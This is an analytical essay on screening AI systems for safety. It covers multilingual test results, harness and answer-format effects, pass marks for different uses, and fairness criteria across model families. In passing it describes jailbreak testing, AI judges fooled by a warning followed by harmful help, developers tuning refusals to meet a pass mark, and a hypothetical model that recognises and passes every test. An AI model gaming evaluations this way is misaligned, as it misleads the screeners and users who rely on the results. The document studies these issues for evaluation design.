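Government institutes have run multilingual safety tests together. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) lists three joint exercises by their international network, the latest in July 2025. In the February 2025 exercise, Singapore's institute led tests of two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. The questions covered privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaks. Human annotators decided whether each response was acceptable.

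Vij and colleagues report average acceptability rates of 85.1 percent for one model and 73.7 percent for the other, but don't identify which is which. Other languages tended to score slightly lower than English, though all were within about 10 to 15 percent of it. The gaps were larger for some harms. On jailbreaks, at least one model gave acceptable responses only about half the time in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili. On privacy, English scored lower than some other languages, about 8 points below the best for one model and 14 for the other. English results are therefore a poor guide to how a model handles a particular harm in another language.

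The AI judge was also less reliable in some languages. It disagreed with the human annotators on 18.9 percent of Japanese responses and 15 percent of Telugu ones, but on no more than 5 percent in four of the ten languages. The most common disagreement arose when a model opened with a warning and then gave harmful help, and the judge accepted the response because of the warning. A screener who relied on this judge would risk more false clearances in Japanese than in the languages where it rarely disagreed with the annotators.

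Automatic grading can also go wrong in other ways. French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi responses tended to avoid blunt refusals, which would seem impolite, so a program that searches for phrases like "I cannot" could miss them. Some Telugu responses were gibberish. Gibberish is harmless, so a model could look safe only because its Telugu was poor, and a later version with better Telugu might not. To guard against this, the institutes also required acceptable responses to be relevant. They added a "not applicable" label for unusual cases.

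The exercise's results are limited because they come from a single run in each language with few annotators, and many questions were translations that kept foreign names and references. The July 2025 exercise, described in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), moved on to agents and tested for fraud and leaks of sensitive information in nine languages.

*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports a smaller experiment that put 75 HarmBench prompts to Llama-3.1-8B in six languages. The model gave no unsafe responses in English, but 35 of its 375 responses in the other five languages were unsafe, with rates from 6.7 percent in Tagalog to 10.7 percent in Swahili and Bengali. If the limit were 5 percent, the model would pass in English and fail in the other five. The exact rates are uncertain because machines did both the translation and the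 grading.

### The same model in different configurations

When the use of an AI system changes, its harness often changes too. Harnesses can greatly affect capability scores, but Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, found smaller average effects on safety scores. He tested six models, each directly and in three harnesses, on benchmarks of bias, truthfulness, refusals and sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them), and analysed 60,112 responses.

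| Configuration | Safe answers |
|---|---|
| Direct question | 75.9% |
| ReAct, a loop of reasoning and tool use | 75.1% |
| Multi-agent, with a critic reviewing the answer | 75.0% |
| Map-reduce, which splits the question into parts | 68.6% |

The map-reduce harness did worst, partly because it usually removed the answer options from the parts of a multiple-choice question. When Gringras restored the options on a sample of questions, four of five models recovered 40 to 91 percent of their losses, while the fifth, Llama 4, recovered none.

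The answer format affected scores more than most of the harnesses did. In a separate experiment, five models answered matched questions in multiple-choice and open-ended form. They scored higher on the open-ended versions, with 99.2 percent compared with 94.3 percent on bias, and 53.3 percent compared with 33.7 percent on resisting sycophancy. A program graded the multiple-choice answers and an AI judge graded the open-ended ones, so the gap could come from the grading as well as the models' behaviour.

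A harness that gave the whole question to several workers and combined their answers made almost no difference within each format. Models got 772 of 1,100 multiple-choice items right with or without it. They got 837 open-ended items right with it and 843 without it. This harness kept the questions intact, so the result does not show that map-reduce would be harmless in a fixed format.

The average effect can also be small even when individual models change a lot. On sycophancy, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8, so the average barely moved. Map-reduce also reduced GPT-5.2's wrongful refusals of harmless requests from 57.1 percent to 37.1 percent, and Llama 4's refusals of harmful requests from 94.4 percent to 83.2 percent. Gringras concludes that evaluators should test every configuration, and shifts this large support that conclusion.

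### Agents and human users

Other studies give more cause for concern about agents. Gringras cites a test of 16 models on 2,000 agent tasks, in which none scored above 60 percent for safety. He also cites a study of 750 tasks for embodied agents, such as robots, in which the agent's design affected safety more than the choice of model did.

These findings are compatible with his own. He asked each model the same questions with and without a harness. Agent tests use different tasks, so a low score on them does not show that the harness made the model less safe. But his ReAct harness offered only a calculator, a scratchpad and a search of the prompt, and models used a tool in about a quarter of the runs. A model that answers questions equally safely with and without a harness may still misuse an email account once it has access to one.

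Human users are another part of the configuration. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that evaluators should measure how much a model increases people's ability to do harm. They propose dividing the performance of people using the model by that of people with only ordinary tools such as web search. They expect this ratio to depend on the users' experience with the model, the tools around it and how long people have to learn.

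The ratio can mislead when groups of users have different success rates without the model. Suppose a model raises novices' success at a harmful task from 1 to 10 percent and experts' from 50 to 60 percent. The ratio is 10 for novices and 1.2 for experts, but the model adds about the same number of successes per 100 attempts in each group, 9 for novices and 10 for experts. Which group matters more depends on how many people in each will use the model and how many of those users intend harm.

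### One battery for a hospital and the public

Suppose a medical assistant and a public chatbot run the same model with different instructions. The assistant's instructions identify its users as hospital staff. A screener gives both systems the same battery of tests, with pass marks like China's. To pass, each system must refuse at least 95 percent of 300 harmful questions, 30 of which ask about fatal doses, and at most 5 percent of 300 everyday legitimate questions.

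| Result | Medical assistant | Public chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Fatal-dose questions refused | 0 of 30 | 21 of 30 |
| Other harmful questions refused | 270 of 270 | 270 of 270 |
| All harmful questions refused | 90% | 97% |
| Legitimate questions refused | 3% | 3% |
| Verdict | Blocked | Cleared |

The screener falsely rejects the assistant for giving answers that hospital staff need. The developer could make the assistant pass by having it refuse 15 of the fatal-dose questions, which would raise its score to exactly 95 percent. The assistant would then refuse half of what pharmacists ask about overdoses, and the over-refusal test would not detect this because it contains only everyday questions.

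The public chatbot passes even though it answers 30 percent of the fatal-dose questions. If 1,000 people in crisis asked it such a question, about 300 would get an answer. The screener wrongly clears it because the other 270 questions outweigh the fatal-dose ones.

Both verdicts change if the screener adapts the battery to the use. For the hospital, the fatal-dose questions belong in the over-refusal test, which the assistant passes, refusing 9 of 330 questions. For the public, the fatal-dose questions need a separate test that a system must pass, and the chatbot fails it, scoring 70 percent when 95 is required.

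Some evidence suggests that models already adjust their answers to who seems to be asking. In IatroBench, a study Gringras cites, all five models that could be compared gave less information about a clinical case when it came as a patient's question than when it came as a doctor's consultation. That may be sensible, but a patient could also get more information by writing like a doctor.

### Separate pass marks or a common one

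The hospital example supports separate pass marks for different uses, because a hospital judges a system by a different criterion than the public does. Swahili speakers need the same protection as English speakers, so the example does not support lower pass marks for some languages. If a bad translation makes an item harder, the screener should fix the item or correct the score. Lowering the pass mark would hide the problem if the model's safeguards are weaker in Swahili.

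Testing each configuration separately requires a lot of grading. Ten languages, four harnesses and two uses make 80 configurations, so at 600 questions each, evaluators would have to grade 48,000 responses. Requiring a system to pass in every language would also be a pass-all rule, so it would block more of the acceptable systems with each language added.

A screener can reduce the cost of testing by running a common core of tests on every system and adding a short set for each use. It can also clear a system only for the languages in which it passed, so that one failure doesn't block it everywhere. Clearing by language works for ordinary users who need good advice in their own language, but not for deliberate misuse, because an English-speaking attacker can translate a request into whichever language has the weakest safeguards. A system's result on misuse tests should therefore be its result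 in the language where it does worst.

Developers could also game separate marks by calling a product "for professionals" to qualify for looser limits on refusals. A screener should ask for evidence that the developer controls access, such as verified hospital accounts. A line in the instructions saying that users are doctors is not enough, because it doesn't keep anyone else out.

Even genuine access controls let some outsiders through. In the painkiller example, 1 in 10,000 hospital staff and 1 in 20 outsiders who ask the question intend harm. With a cut-off of 1 percent, the assistant should keep answering until outsiders ask almost 20 percent of the questions. If a harmful answer were 999 times as bad as a needless refusal, that share would be under 2 percent. A screener who sets a separate mark for hospitals therefore needs to estimate how many outsiders will get in, and should check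 the estimate after release.

A common pass mark avoids that estimate and gives every developer the same target. It makes most sense when nobody can control how a system is used, as with a model whose weights anyone can download. Even if the developer intends such a model for hospitals, the screener should judge it by the pass mark for public use.

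## Equal error rates across model families

When an acceptable model fails a screen, its developer may suspect that the tests favour competitors' models. The developer may be right, because test items, harnesses and AI judges can all favour some model families. Whether the resulting errors are unfair depends partly on who objects to them.

### Who can complain about an error

Developers compete, so a developer can complain if a screen blocks its acceptable systems more often than a rival's. Buyers rely on the verdicts, so they can complain if a clearance is weaker evidence of acceptability for one model family than for another. People harmed by a falsely cleared system may never have heard of the screen, and their complaint is that the system was cleared at all.

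The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* counts both comparative and non-comparative complaints as part of the debate about fair algorithms. The developer's complaint is comparative, since it is much weaker if the screen blocks rivals' systems just as often. Someone harmed by a falsely cleared chatbot has a non-comparative complaint, because they are no better off if the screen misses flaws equally often in every model family.

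A screener could try to meet any of three criteria:

- **Equal false clearance**: an unacceptable system has the same chance of passing the screen whichever family it belongs to.
- **Equal false rejection**: an acceptable system has the same chance of failing the screen whichever family it belongs to, so retention is equal too.
- **Equal clearance precision**: cleared systems are equally likely to be acceptable in every family.

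Research on algorithmic decisions about people uses other names for these criteria. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) calls equal false rejection "equal opportunity" and equal rates of both errors "equalized odds". Equal precision corresponds to what *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) calls "predictive parity".

### How the combination rule magnifies a small bias

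Suppose a battery has ten independent tests. Each test has a false-alarm rate of 5 percent for family X and 10 percent for family Y, and a miss rate of 30 percent for both.

| Rule | Retention, X | Retention, Y | Gap in points | False clearance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 95% | 90% | 5 | 30% |
| 10 of 10 | 60% | 35% | 25 | 0.0006% |
| 9 of 10 | 91% | 74% | 18 | 0.014% |
| 8 of 10 | 99% | 93% | 6 | 0.16% |

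Under pass-all, an acceptable system from X is 1.06 times as likely to pass each test as one from Y, and 1.7 times as likely to pass all ten. *Fair Pipelines* (Bower, Strauss and colleagues, 2017) proves that such ratios multiply across two successive decisions, such as choosing whom to interview and whom to hire. The proof doesn't require the decisions to be independent, but each ratio must compare people who are suited to the job itself and have reached that stage. An interview panel that treats everyone with a good CV alike can still turn away suitable people who were never taught to write one. Similarly, a grader that searches for set phrases can fail acceptable models that refuse in other words.

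More lenient rules shrink the gap in retention between families X and Y, but they increase the ratio of Y's false-rejection rate to X's. The pass-all rule blocks 65 percent of Y's acceptable systems and 40 percent of X's, a ratio of 1.6. The 8-of-10 rule blocks 7 percent of Y's and 1.2 percent of X's, a ratio of about six.

For developers, the difference in error rates is usually the better measure. Chouldechova shows that if everyone rated high-risk receives the same extra penalty, the average extra burden on a group is that penalty times the difference in rates. If a block delays a release by 12 weeks, Y's acceptable systems lose an average of three weeks more than X's under pass-all, but only about five days more under the 8-of-10 rule. However, the 8-of-10 rule produces more false clearances, and correlated tests would increase them further.

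Equal error rates on each test do not guarantee equal error rates for the combined screen. *Fairness Under Composition* (2018) shows that decisions that each satisfy a group fairness criterion can violate it when combined. Suppose each of ten tests has a 5 percent false-alarm rate for both model families, X and Y, but X's false alarms are independent across tests while Y's always fall on the same few systems. Requiring systems to pass all ten tests then retains about 60 percent of X's acceptable systems and 95 percent of Y's.

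### Why the criteria conflict

Even unbiased tests can't usually satisfy all three criteria if the families have different base rates. With b for a family's base rate, cleared acceptable systems make up a share (1 − b) × retention of its pool, and cleared unacceptable ones a share b × false clearance. The ratio of unacceptable to acceptable systems among those cleared is also (1 − precision)/precision. Setting the two expressions for this ratio equal and rearranging gives

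false clearance = [(1 − b)/b] × [(1 − precision)/precision] × retention.

Chouldechova's identity, applied to screening, means that two model families with equal precision and equal retention but different base rates must have different false-clearance rates.

Suppose 10 percent of X's systems and 40 percent of Y's are unacceptable, and the screener has 95 percent precision and 90 percent retention for both.

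| Per 1,000 systems | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | 100 | 400 |
| Acceptable and cleared | 810 | 540 |
| Unacceptable and cleared | 43 | 28 |
| False-clearance rate | 43% | 7% |

Such a large share of family X's systems are acceptable that the screen can let through almost half of the unacceptable ones before precision drops to 95 percent. If the screener instead cut X's false-clearance rate to 7 percent while retaining the same share of acceptable systems, precision would be 99 percent for X and 95 percent for Y.

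The best-known dispute of this kind concerned COMPAS, a tool that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS rated black defendants high-risk far more often than white defendants. Chouldechova (2016), a shorter version of the same paper, gives the rates as 45 percent for black defendants and 23 percent for white defendants. Among those who did reoffend, COMPAS rated 28 percent of black defendants and 48 percent of white defendants low-risk. The tool's maker replied that a high-risk rating was about equally reliable for both groups. Both claims were correct. Because recorded reoffending rates differed, at 51 percent for black defendants and 39 percent for white defendants, equal reliability made some imbalance in the error rates inevitable.

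Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a similar result for risk scores. They ask for three things, here put in terms of AI systems:

- **Calibration**: among systems with a score of 20 percent, 20 percent are unacceptable in each family, and likewise for every other score.
- **Balance for unacceptable systems**: their average score is the same in each family.
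- **Balance for acceptable systems**: their average score is the same in each family.

A method can meet all three only if the families have equal base rates or the available evidence perfectly predicts every system's status. It can come close to meeting all three only if one of these conditions nearly holds.

With pass/fail verdicts, equal error rates produce equal precision if both families have the same base rate, so the criteria no longer conflict. Perfect prediction also removes the conflict because there are no errors. But a screen can make many errors and still have equal false clearance, retention and precision across families. For example, if no unacceptable systems pass and half of the acceptable ones do in each family, both families have zero false clearance, 50 percent retention and 100 percent precision. A very strict screen may therefore come close to equality by rejecting half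 of the acceptable systems.

Another option is to replace calibration with Spanning, a weaker condition that Nielsen and Stewart (2024) propose in *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*. Spanning is compatible with equalized odds outside the trivial cases, but a buyer who wants clearance to mean the same for every model family would have to decide whether it is enough.

### The case for equal false clearance

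People deserve the same protection from a dangerous system no matter who built it. Deliberate misuse is another reason to care about differences between families. An attacker can choose among all the cleared models, so low false-clearance rates in four families help little if the fifth has a high rate.

But a screener can equalise the rates by making the better ones worse, which protects nobody. Equal rates can also produce unequal numbers of errors. With a false-clearance rate of 7 percent for both families, the screen would clear about 7 unacceptable systems per 1,000 from X and 28 per 1,000 from Y. The harm also depends on how people use the cleared systems, and one falsely cleared chatbot with 100 million users may do more damage than all the other falsely cleared systems together. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, argues more generally that an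 algorithm's statistical properties have at best a nebulous relationship with outcomes for people.

A ceiling on the false-clearance rate that applies to every family would serve the public better than a requirement that the rates be equal. A screener could set the ceiling lower for systems that many people will use, and would have no reason to worsen one family's rate to match another's.

### The case for equal false rejection

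Hardt and colleagues argue that people who would repay a loan should have an equal chance of getting one. By the same reasoning, a developer with an acceptable system should not lose customers because the tests work poorly on its models. This matters to buyers too, because a screen that keeps blocking one developer's good products leaves them with less choice.

Hardt and colleagues also expect their criterion to improve incentives, because it shifts the burden of poor predictions from the disadvantaged group to the decision-maker. A regulator bound by the criterion could not keep blocking a larger share of Y's acceptable systems than of X's. It would have to relax the screen for Y or tighten it for X until it found better tests. Until then, relaxing the screen would clear more unacceptable systems and tightening it would block more acceptable ones from X, but the regulator may bear little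 of the burden in either case.

Requiring equal error rates can also create an incentive to make a screener less accurate for one model family. In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) made risk predictions for black defendants in the COMPAS data steadily less accurate by grouping high-risk and low-risk people together and giving each group its average score. The false positive rate for black defendants fell, but it matched the rate for white defendants only once the predictions for black defendants were barely better than chance. Equal error rates are therefore poor evidence that a screener's tests are equally informative about every family.

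### The case for equal precision

A hospital that buys a cleared assistant usually sees the verdict but not the evidence behind it. If 99 percent of cleared systems from one family are acceptable but only 95 percent from another, the hospital would want to know about the difference but could not learn of it from the verdict alone.

Equalising precision can mean careless screening of families with good records, as with X's 43 percent false-clearance rate. It also allows decisions that ignore the individual system. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that estimates risk from an applicant's postcode alone. If black and white applicants from the same area default equally often, the scores are calibrated, yet the bank can use them to turn away creditworthy black applicants who live in high-risk areas. A screener who judged models only by their developer's past record could also produce calibrated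 scores and still block a good model from a developer with several bad ones.

Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, adds that nobody in ordinary hiring thinks a lack of calibration entails unfair bias. A screener who can estimate precision for each family well enough to equalise it can also solve the buyer's problem more simply, by publishing the estimates and letting buyers take them into account.

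### One risk threshold for every family

Corbett-Davies and Goel reject equal error rates as a goal. They would estimate each case's risk as accurately as possible, apply one cut-off to everyone and accept whatever error rates follow. By this argument, two AI systems should get the same verdict if they are equally likely to be unacceptable and mistakes about them would do equal harm.

Suppose the cut-off is 10 percent and the risk estimates are correct for both families.

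| Risk of being unacceptable | Systems from X | Systems from Y | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80 | 20 | Cleared |
| 8% | 10 | 50 | Cleared |
| 50% | 10 | 30 | Blocked |

On average, the screen wrongly blocks 5 percent of X's acceptable systems and 19 percent of Y's. Precision is 98 percent for X and 94 percent for Y. To lower Y's false-rejection rate to X's, the screener must clear about 21 of the 30 systems from Y that have an even chance of being unacceptable. That would let through about 11 more unacceptable systems.

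Fair treatment depends on where the cut-off lies, but error rates also depend on how many systems lie far from it. Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality. Corbett-Davies and Goel calculate that the best way to equalise false positive rates in the COMPAS data would be to replace a common cut-off of 25 percent with cut-offs of 17 percent for one group and 31 percent for the other.

The philosopher Brian Hedden similarly concludes in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* that most statistical criteria are not necessary for fairness. In his example, each person holds a coin with a known chance of landing heads, and an algorithm predicts the result from that chance alone. If the coins in one room happen to have different chances from those in another, the error rates can differ between the rooms, though the algorithm seems to wrong nobody. A reply, summarized by the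 Montreal AI Ethics Institute, accepts that the criteria are not necessary for every system but argues that they might be necessary for some of the most widely used ones.

The coin example assumes that the algorithm knows the exact chances, and no AI screener does. If the tests overestimate the risk of Y's models, a single cut-off on the estimates holds Y to a stricter standard. Improving the estimates might also mean counting a developer's past failures against its next model, which disadvantages a developer that has improved and isn't possible for a newcomer with no record.

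Some errors may also do more harm than others, and Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that this can justify different cut-offs. For example, blocking a dominant company's only serious competitor may do more harm than blocking one of ten similar products. A regulator who gives weight to this should openly include it in the estimated harm of a false rejection. Equalising error rates would be a poor substitute, because the rates do not depend on how much competition there is.

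Despite these objections, a common risk threshold is the most defensible starting point for a safety screen, since evaluators who use it never favor a riskier system over a safer one just to equalize error rates. Unequal error rates are still a useful warning, because biased tests also produce them.

### What carries over from fairness between people

The identity holds for any two groups, so the same conflict arises between model families. The moral reasons for equal treatment apply less easily to them. Race and gender matter in lending partly because people do not choose them and because past discrimination has disadvantaged some groups. A model family is a line of products, and any claim to equal treatment comes from the people who build it, use it or benefit from competition.

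Anyone who objects to a gap between groups has to decide which groups count. *Relative notions of fairness* in Fairness and Machine Learning discusses this question. For AI screening, a gap between small and large developers may matter more than a gap between two large companies. Chouldechova warns that equal overall error rates can hide unequal rates within subgroups. For example, a screen could have the same overall error rates for two model families but wrongly block far more of one family's small models.

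Each family also contains few systems, and they are closely related. Suppose a screen blocks one of the ten known acceptable systems from family Y. The estimated false-rejection rate is 10 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.3 to 45 percent, even if the ten are independent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between rates of 5 and 10 percent, the screener would need about 435 independent acceptable systems from each family, and more if the systems were related checkpoints. It may also be unclear which family a system belongs to when one company fine-tunes another's base model.

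What the screener learns may soon be out of date, since a new training method can change both a family's base rate and how well the tests detect its flaws. Developers can also change their statistics on purpose. Suppose Y submits ten acceptable models and the screen blocks three. If Y then submits 20 tiny, harmless models that all pass, its false-rejection rate falls from 30 to 10 percent, though the same three models are still blocked. Defendants cannot do this, but Corbett-Davies and Goel point out that prosecutors can produce the same effect by arresting more low-risk people.

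### Family-specific pass marks

Hardt and colleagues show how to achieve equal opportunity by giving each group its own cut-off. Equalising both kinds of error may also require some random decisions. A screener would then clear some borderline systems by lottery, which would be hard to defend to a developer whose system was rejected or to someone harmed by a system that was cleared.

In the ten-test example, the screener could require nine passes from X and eight from Y. Retention would then be 91 percent for X and 93 percent for Y, but an unacceptable system from Y would be 11 times as likely to get through as one from X.

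A common risk threshold can lead to different pass marks for different model families. Suppose half of each family's systems are unacceptable, and the screener blocks any system with more than a 1 percent chance of being unacceptable. A failed test divides the odds that a system is acceptable by 14 for family X but only by 7 for family Y, because the tests produce more false alarms for Y's systems. After eight passes and two failures, a system from X has a 1.9 percent chance of being unacceptable and one from Y has a 0.7 percent chance, so the screener should block the first and clear the second.

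Similarly, Corbett-Davies and Goel found that women with a COMPAS score of seven reoffended about as often as men with a score of five, so treating equal scores alike was unduly harsh on women. Wisconsin uses separate risk tools for men and women for this reason.

Family-specific pass marks are therefore not unfair in principle, but they depend on figures that the screener may not have. If 60 percent of Y's systems were unacceptable instead of half, the Y system with eight passes would have a 1.1 percent chance of being unacceptable, and the screener should block it. A looser mark for Y would also encourage other developers to build on Y's base model to qualify for it. Every developer would also have a reason to argue that the tests are biased against its own models.

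If the screener knows why a test gives more false alarms for one model family, such as a badly translated item, repairing the test is better than loosening the pass mark for that family. Unlike a looser pass mark, the repair also makes the test more informative. Separate pass marks make most sense as a temporary measure, with a fixed end date, when the screener has measured the bias but cannot yet repair the test.

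### Can anyone estimate the rates?

We cannot work out a model family's error rates from its pass rate alone. Suppose 88.5 percent of family X's systems pass a test and 75.5 percent of family Y's do. If the test has a miss rate of 30 percent and a false-alarm rate of 5 percent for both families, the gap could arise because 10 percent of X's systems and 30 percent of Y's are unacceptable. It could also arise if 10 percent of each family's systems are unacceptable but the false-alarm rate for Y is about 19 percent. A looser pass mark for Y would be dangerous in the first case and might be fair in the second.

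With three tests, statisticians can sometimes estimate error rates without knowing any system's true status. Three pass/fail tests have eight possible patterns of results. The shares of systems showing each pattern add up to 1, so only seven are independent, which is just enough to estimate a base rate, three miss rates and three false-alarm rates. A screener could do this separately for each model family.

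The method assumes that the tests err independently, but AI tests often don't. Suppose all of Y's 100 models are acceptable, but the three tests share a grader that wrongly fails the same 20 models every time. The results look exactly as they would if the tests were perfect and 20 models were unacceptable, so the method would judge those 20 models unacceptable and miss the bias against Y. It would also judge an unacceptable model acceptable if the model recognised and passed every test.

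Screeners could instead compare how cleared systems from each family turn out, though they seldom observe what blocked ones would have done. If minority borrowers repay their loans more often than white borrowers, the lender may have demanded more of them, but Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, show that repayment rates can also differ without discrimination. In the earlier example with a 10 percent cut-off, comparing outcomes would suggest that the screener had been more lenient with Y, although both families faced the same standard. Simoiu and colleagues' alternative estimates the cut-offs and the distributions of risk together, but they applied it to 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina, and AI screeners have far fewer systems to work with.

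To estimate error rates reliably, evaluators need some systems in each family whose true status is known. Experts could investigate a random sample of each developer's systems in depth, or evaluators could plant the same flaws in models from different families and see which flawed models the battery misses.

A search found no published audits that estimate false clearance and false rejection separately for each model family. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It compares an automated judge with human labels separately for models from four developers, but this measures errors in judging single responses rather than whole systems.

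Errors in judging individual responses can distort verdicts on systems. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), which measures how systems respond to attempts to get around their safeguards, reports that its evaluators accept 16.4 percent of hazardous responses and flag 37.9 percent of safe ones. MLCommons warns that comparing a system with a reference system may not cancel these errors, because error rates can differ between systems. Suppose two systems each give hazardous responses 5 percent of the time, and the evaluators flag 30 percent of one system's safe responses and 45 percent of the other's. The measured rates of hazardous responses would be about 33 and 47 percent, and the developer of the system with the higher rate would need human labels for both systems to show that they were equally safe.

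## Giving similar systems the same verdict

A screen can have the same error rates for every model family and still clear one system while blocking another just like it. The developer of the blocked system can object that like cases should be treated alike. Computer scientists call this principle individual fairness, and *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) connects it with Aristotle's idea of "justice as consistency".

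### How far verdicts may differ

Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, turned the principle into a formula. It needs a measure of distance, d(x, y), which is 0 if two cases are alike in every way that matters to the decision and close to 1 if they are very different. The decision-maker gives each case x a set of probabilities M(x), one for each possible outcome. The condition is

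D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y),

where D measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are. Mathematicians call this a Lipschitz condition. If a screen can only clear or block, a natural choice for D is the difference between the two systems' chances of clearance. Two systems at a distance of 0.05 may then differ by at most 5 percentage points.

A screen can meet this condition and still be useless. A lottery that gave every system a 50% chance of being cleared would meet it. Dwork and colleagues therefore look for the rule with the lowest expected loss among those that qualify. The condition also puts no limit on how much verdicts can differ between very different systems. If a safe system and a dangerous one are at a distance of 1, a screener could block the safe one and clear the dangerous one without violating the condition.

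Treating similar systems alike also does not guarantee equal clearance rates for different model families. Dwork and colleagues prove that it guarantees equal rates for two groups only if the groups contain nearly the same mix of cases.

Even if every test meets the condition, the combined screen may not, because requiring a system to pass every test magnifies small differences. If one system passes each of five independent tests 90 percent of the time and another passes each 88 percent of the time, their pass rates differ by 2 points on any one test but by about 6 points overall.

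### Why a pass mark breaks the condition

Suppose one model refuses 94.9 percent of harmful requests and another refuses 95.1 percent. A screener that knew these rates exactly and applied China's 95 percent pass mark would always reject the first model and always clear the second, even though few users could tell them apart.

Random sampling makes the jump at the pass mark more gradual. With 300 questions, models with true refusal rates of 94 and 96 percent have chances of passing that differ by 57 percentage points. With 3,000 questions, the gap grows to about 99 points. The longer test is more accurate, but it gives models on either side of the mark less similar chances of passing.

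A screener can defend a sharp pass mark. If the mark reflects the relative harm of wrongly clearing and wrongly blocking a system, then clearing and blocking have almost the same expected harm for a system right at the mark, so the public loses little either way. However, a developer whose system is blocked may still lose a whole release.

Graded verdicts make the loss smaller. A screener could block models that refuse less than 90 percent of harmful requests, clear those between 90 and 95 percent for vetted users, and clear the rest for everyone. A model at 94.9 percent would then lose part of its market instead of all of it. But each new boundary between grades can separate similar systems, and a buyer who accepts only the top grade is still using a pass mark. Conditions that change gradually, such as a cap on users that rises with the score, avoid the jump between grades.

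Retesting systems that score close to the pass mark reduces the role of luck, although it doesn't move the mark. The screener should retest narrow passes as well as narrow failures, because retesting only the failures gives unacceptable systems extra chances to pass.

### Identical copies with different verdicts

Luck can separate two systems even when they are the same. Suppose a system passes each of five independent tests with probability 0.9. Under pass-all, its chance of clearance is 0.9⁵, or 59 percent. If a developer submits two identical copies, the probability that they get different verdicts is

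2 × 0.59 × 0.41 = 0.48.

If a system has probability G of being cleared, two copies of it receive different verdicts with probability 2G(1 − G), which peaks at 50 percent when G is one half.

| Rule | Chance of clearance | Copies get different verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| One test | 90% | 18% |
| 5 of 5 | 59% | 48% |
| 4 of 5 | 92% | 15% |
| 5 of 5, majority of three runs on each test | 87% | 23% |
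| 5 of 5, majority of five runs on each test | 96% | 8% |

Dwork and colleagues' formula allows this kind of inconsistency. Two copies of a system have the same chance of clearance, so they satisfy the formula even when one passes and the other fails.

A false-alarm rate does not show whether similar systems get the same verdict either. If a test fails 10 percent of acceptable systems, every acceptable system might fail one run in ten, or a tenth of them might fail every run. In the second case, two copies of a system would always get the same verdict. Distinguishing these cases requires running the test repeatedly on the same system.

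Taking the majority result of several runs makes verdicts more predictable, including the wrong ones. Suppose an unacceptable system has an 80 percent chance of passing each run. Under pass-all, the screener clears it 33 percent of the time with single runs and 58 percent of the time with a majority of three runs on each test. A screener who adds repeat runs may therefore need to raise the pass marks.

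### Who decides what counts as similar

Dwork and colleagues consider access to a good measure of distance one of the most challenging parts of their approach. They want the measure to be public and open to revision, and suggest that a regulator might impose it or a civil rights organisation propose it. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) illustrates the difficulty with two job applicants. Both have a year's experience, but one has a bachelor's degree and the other a master's, and it is unclear how far apart they are. Similarly, someone screening AI systems might have to decide whether internet access separates two chatbots more than a 2-point difference in refusals does.

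Asking people about particular pairs is one way to avoid writing down a full measure of similarity. *Providing a Philosophical Critique and Guidance of Fairness Metrics* (2021) discusses Ilvento's proposal to use a human arbiter. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) considers a panel of experts who score a small sample of pairs. Because no such sample can guarantee fair treatment of every pair, the paper aims for a weaker guarantee.

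For a safety screen, the ideal measure would be the risk each system poses in use, but that is close to what the battery is meant to estimate. In practice, the measure has to rely on things that someone can check separately from the tests, such as a system's weights, safeguards, tools and users.

### Three hard cases

The table compares four measures of similarity on three pairs of systems.

| Pair | Weights | Scores | Underlying capability | Risk in use |
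|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Identical | Fairly close on general work, far apart on cyber | Identical | Depends on safeguards and access |
| A model and its fine-tuned derivative | Often nearly identical | May be equal | Often close | Can differ greatly |
| An open-weight and a hosted model | Different | Equal | May differ | Usually higher for the open model |

Fable and Mythos are two configurations of one Anthropic model. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Fable is for general use and has safeguards that block risky work in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos has looser safeguards and is limited to vetted users. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Mythos scored 60.9 percent and Fable 55.8 percent, a gap about twice its standard error. They differ widely on cyber tests, where Mythos without safeguards built working exploits in 245 of 250 attempts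 on known Firefox flaws. Fable's safeguards trigger on such tests and usually hand the task to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so Anthropic considers Fable's cyber performance nearly identical to Opus 4.8's.

"Same weights" is a misleading description of what users get, because another model may write some of the replies in a conversation with Fable. In Anthropic's audit of the deployed systems, handing conversations over to other models made behaviour slightly worse on several measures, because the replacements were less well aligned.

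Whether Fable and Mythos deserve the same verdict depends on the risk. Someone who stole the weights would get the same model either way, so a screen for theft should treat them alike. A screen for misuse by customers should treat them differently if Fable's safeguards hold. One outside firm attacked those safeguards for about 74 hours with more than 6,500 requests and found neither a universal jailbreak nor a way to get a complete working exploit from Fable alone. If someone found a reliable jailbreak, the public could use Fable much as vetted users use Mythos.

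Comparing weights can also miss important differences between a model and its fine-tuned derivative. A short round of fine-tuning may change the weights very little and leave knowledge scores unchanged, yet remove most of the model's refusals. The screener should repeat at least the safeguard tests before extending the original's verdict to the derivative.

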